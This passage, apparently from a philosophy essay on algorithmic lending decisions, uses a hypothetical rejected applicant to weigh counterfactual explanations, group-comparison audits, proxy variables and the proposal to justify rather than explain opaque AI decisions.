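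Negative evidence is the result of a paired test, so it can miss the same causes. P's lender could truthfully write that a different ethnicity would not have got P the loan. That would be as misleading as saying nothing, and more reassuring. Positive evidence makes up for this in P's case, because the lender can't name any change within P's control that would have led to approval. This alerts P to a problem without identifying it. But the lender using Rule C can meet both requirements, which the paper presents as sufficient for a good explanation, so Rule C is a counterexample. To find the missing cause, the lender would have to repeat the test on sex for other versions of the applicant, including one with little debt.

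The paper also argues that a lender that has treated someone fairly doesn't owe her advice on how to succeed next time, because people can have an interest in a benefit such as advice without having a right to it. This may be correct, but P's complaint is that the lender sent P off to get a contract that wouldn't help. The lender had a duty not to do that, even if it had no duty to advise P.

### Auditing the whole system

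An auditor can examine the whole system, not just the reasons that fit in a letter. She can read the code in confidence, which protects trade secrets, and test the system on applicants of every kind. If applicants know that she would probably have found and reported a rule that uses ethnicity, they also have more reason to trust a letter that doesn't mention ethnicity.

Many audits compare how often a system accepts people from different groups. Suppose that 1,000 people outside P's ethnic group and 200 people in it apply under Rule B. The system accepts the 600 outsiders who have long contracts and nobody from the group. Acceptance rates of 60% and 0% suggest discrimination, but the lender might reply that people in the group tend to have short contracts. If 50 of them have long contracts, the auditor can compare only applicants with long contracts, and she finds that the system accepts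 all 600 outsiders and none of the 50. If all 200 have short contracts, she can't use past decisions to answer the lender's objection and has to use invented applications.

Comparisons between groups also work when a lender uses proxies, as long as the auditor knows who belongs to which group. But they can't show by themselves that the lender used a forbidden factor. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* reports that in 2019 the median wealth of American families was about $24,000 for Black families and $188,000 for white families. A lender that considered only wealth would accept the two groups at very different rates. Whether that is unfair depends on how much weight one gives to past injustice, and equalising the rates could mean treating two people with the same finances differently. Even if an audit shows that the lender discriminates, P still needs an explanation addressed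 to P to find out whether a longer contract would help.

### Justifying decisions instead of explaining them

Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is a mistake. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which someone actually acted on, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not anyone acted on them. They argue that an effective explanation of an AI decision would have to give motivating reasons, which the software now used to explain opaque models can't provide. A justification needs only normative reasons, so they conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, add that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, contesting decisions and planning than seeing how the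 algorithm works.

P's case is a serious difficulty for this proposal if it applies to individual decisions. The short contract is a good reason to refuse P, so the refusal is justified, and the lender can say so in the same letter that misled P. But this justification neither helps P plan nor reveals the bias. Overdetermined decisions are the worst cases for this approach because they have a good reason as well as a bad one.

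The proposal is more convincing for whole models, the subject of Babic and colleagues' conclusion. Nobody can justify Rule B, because there is no good reason for half of it. But when a model is too opaque for anyone to state its rule, people may try to justify it by its results instead, and a model can get good results while following a rule like this. If a system refuses everyone in an ethnic group that makes up 1% of applicants, and decides correctly about everyone else, it is at least 99% accurate. To justify the model, someone still has to check that it contains no such rule, which requires the tests that justification was supposed to replace.

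*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) points out that to contest a decision, people need to know its rationale as well as how the system works. The rationale matters most for proxies, because none of the tests can distinguish a lender that avoids districts 7 and 9 because of floods from one whose system learned to avoid them from prejudiced loan officers. If an applicant could make both lenders justify the rule, only the first could support it, by producing flood records.
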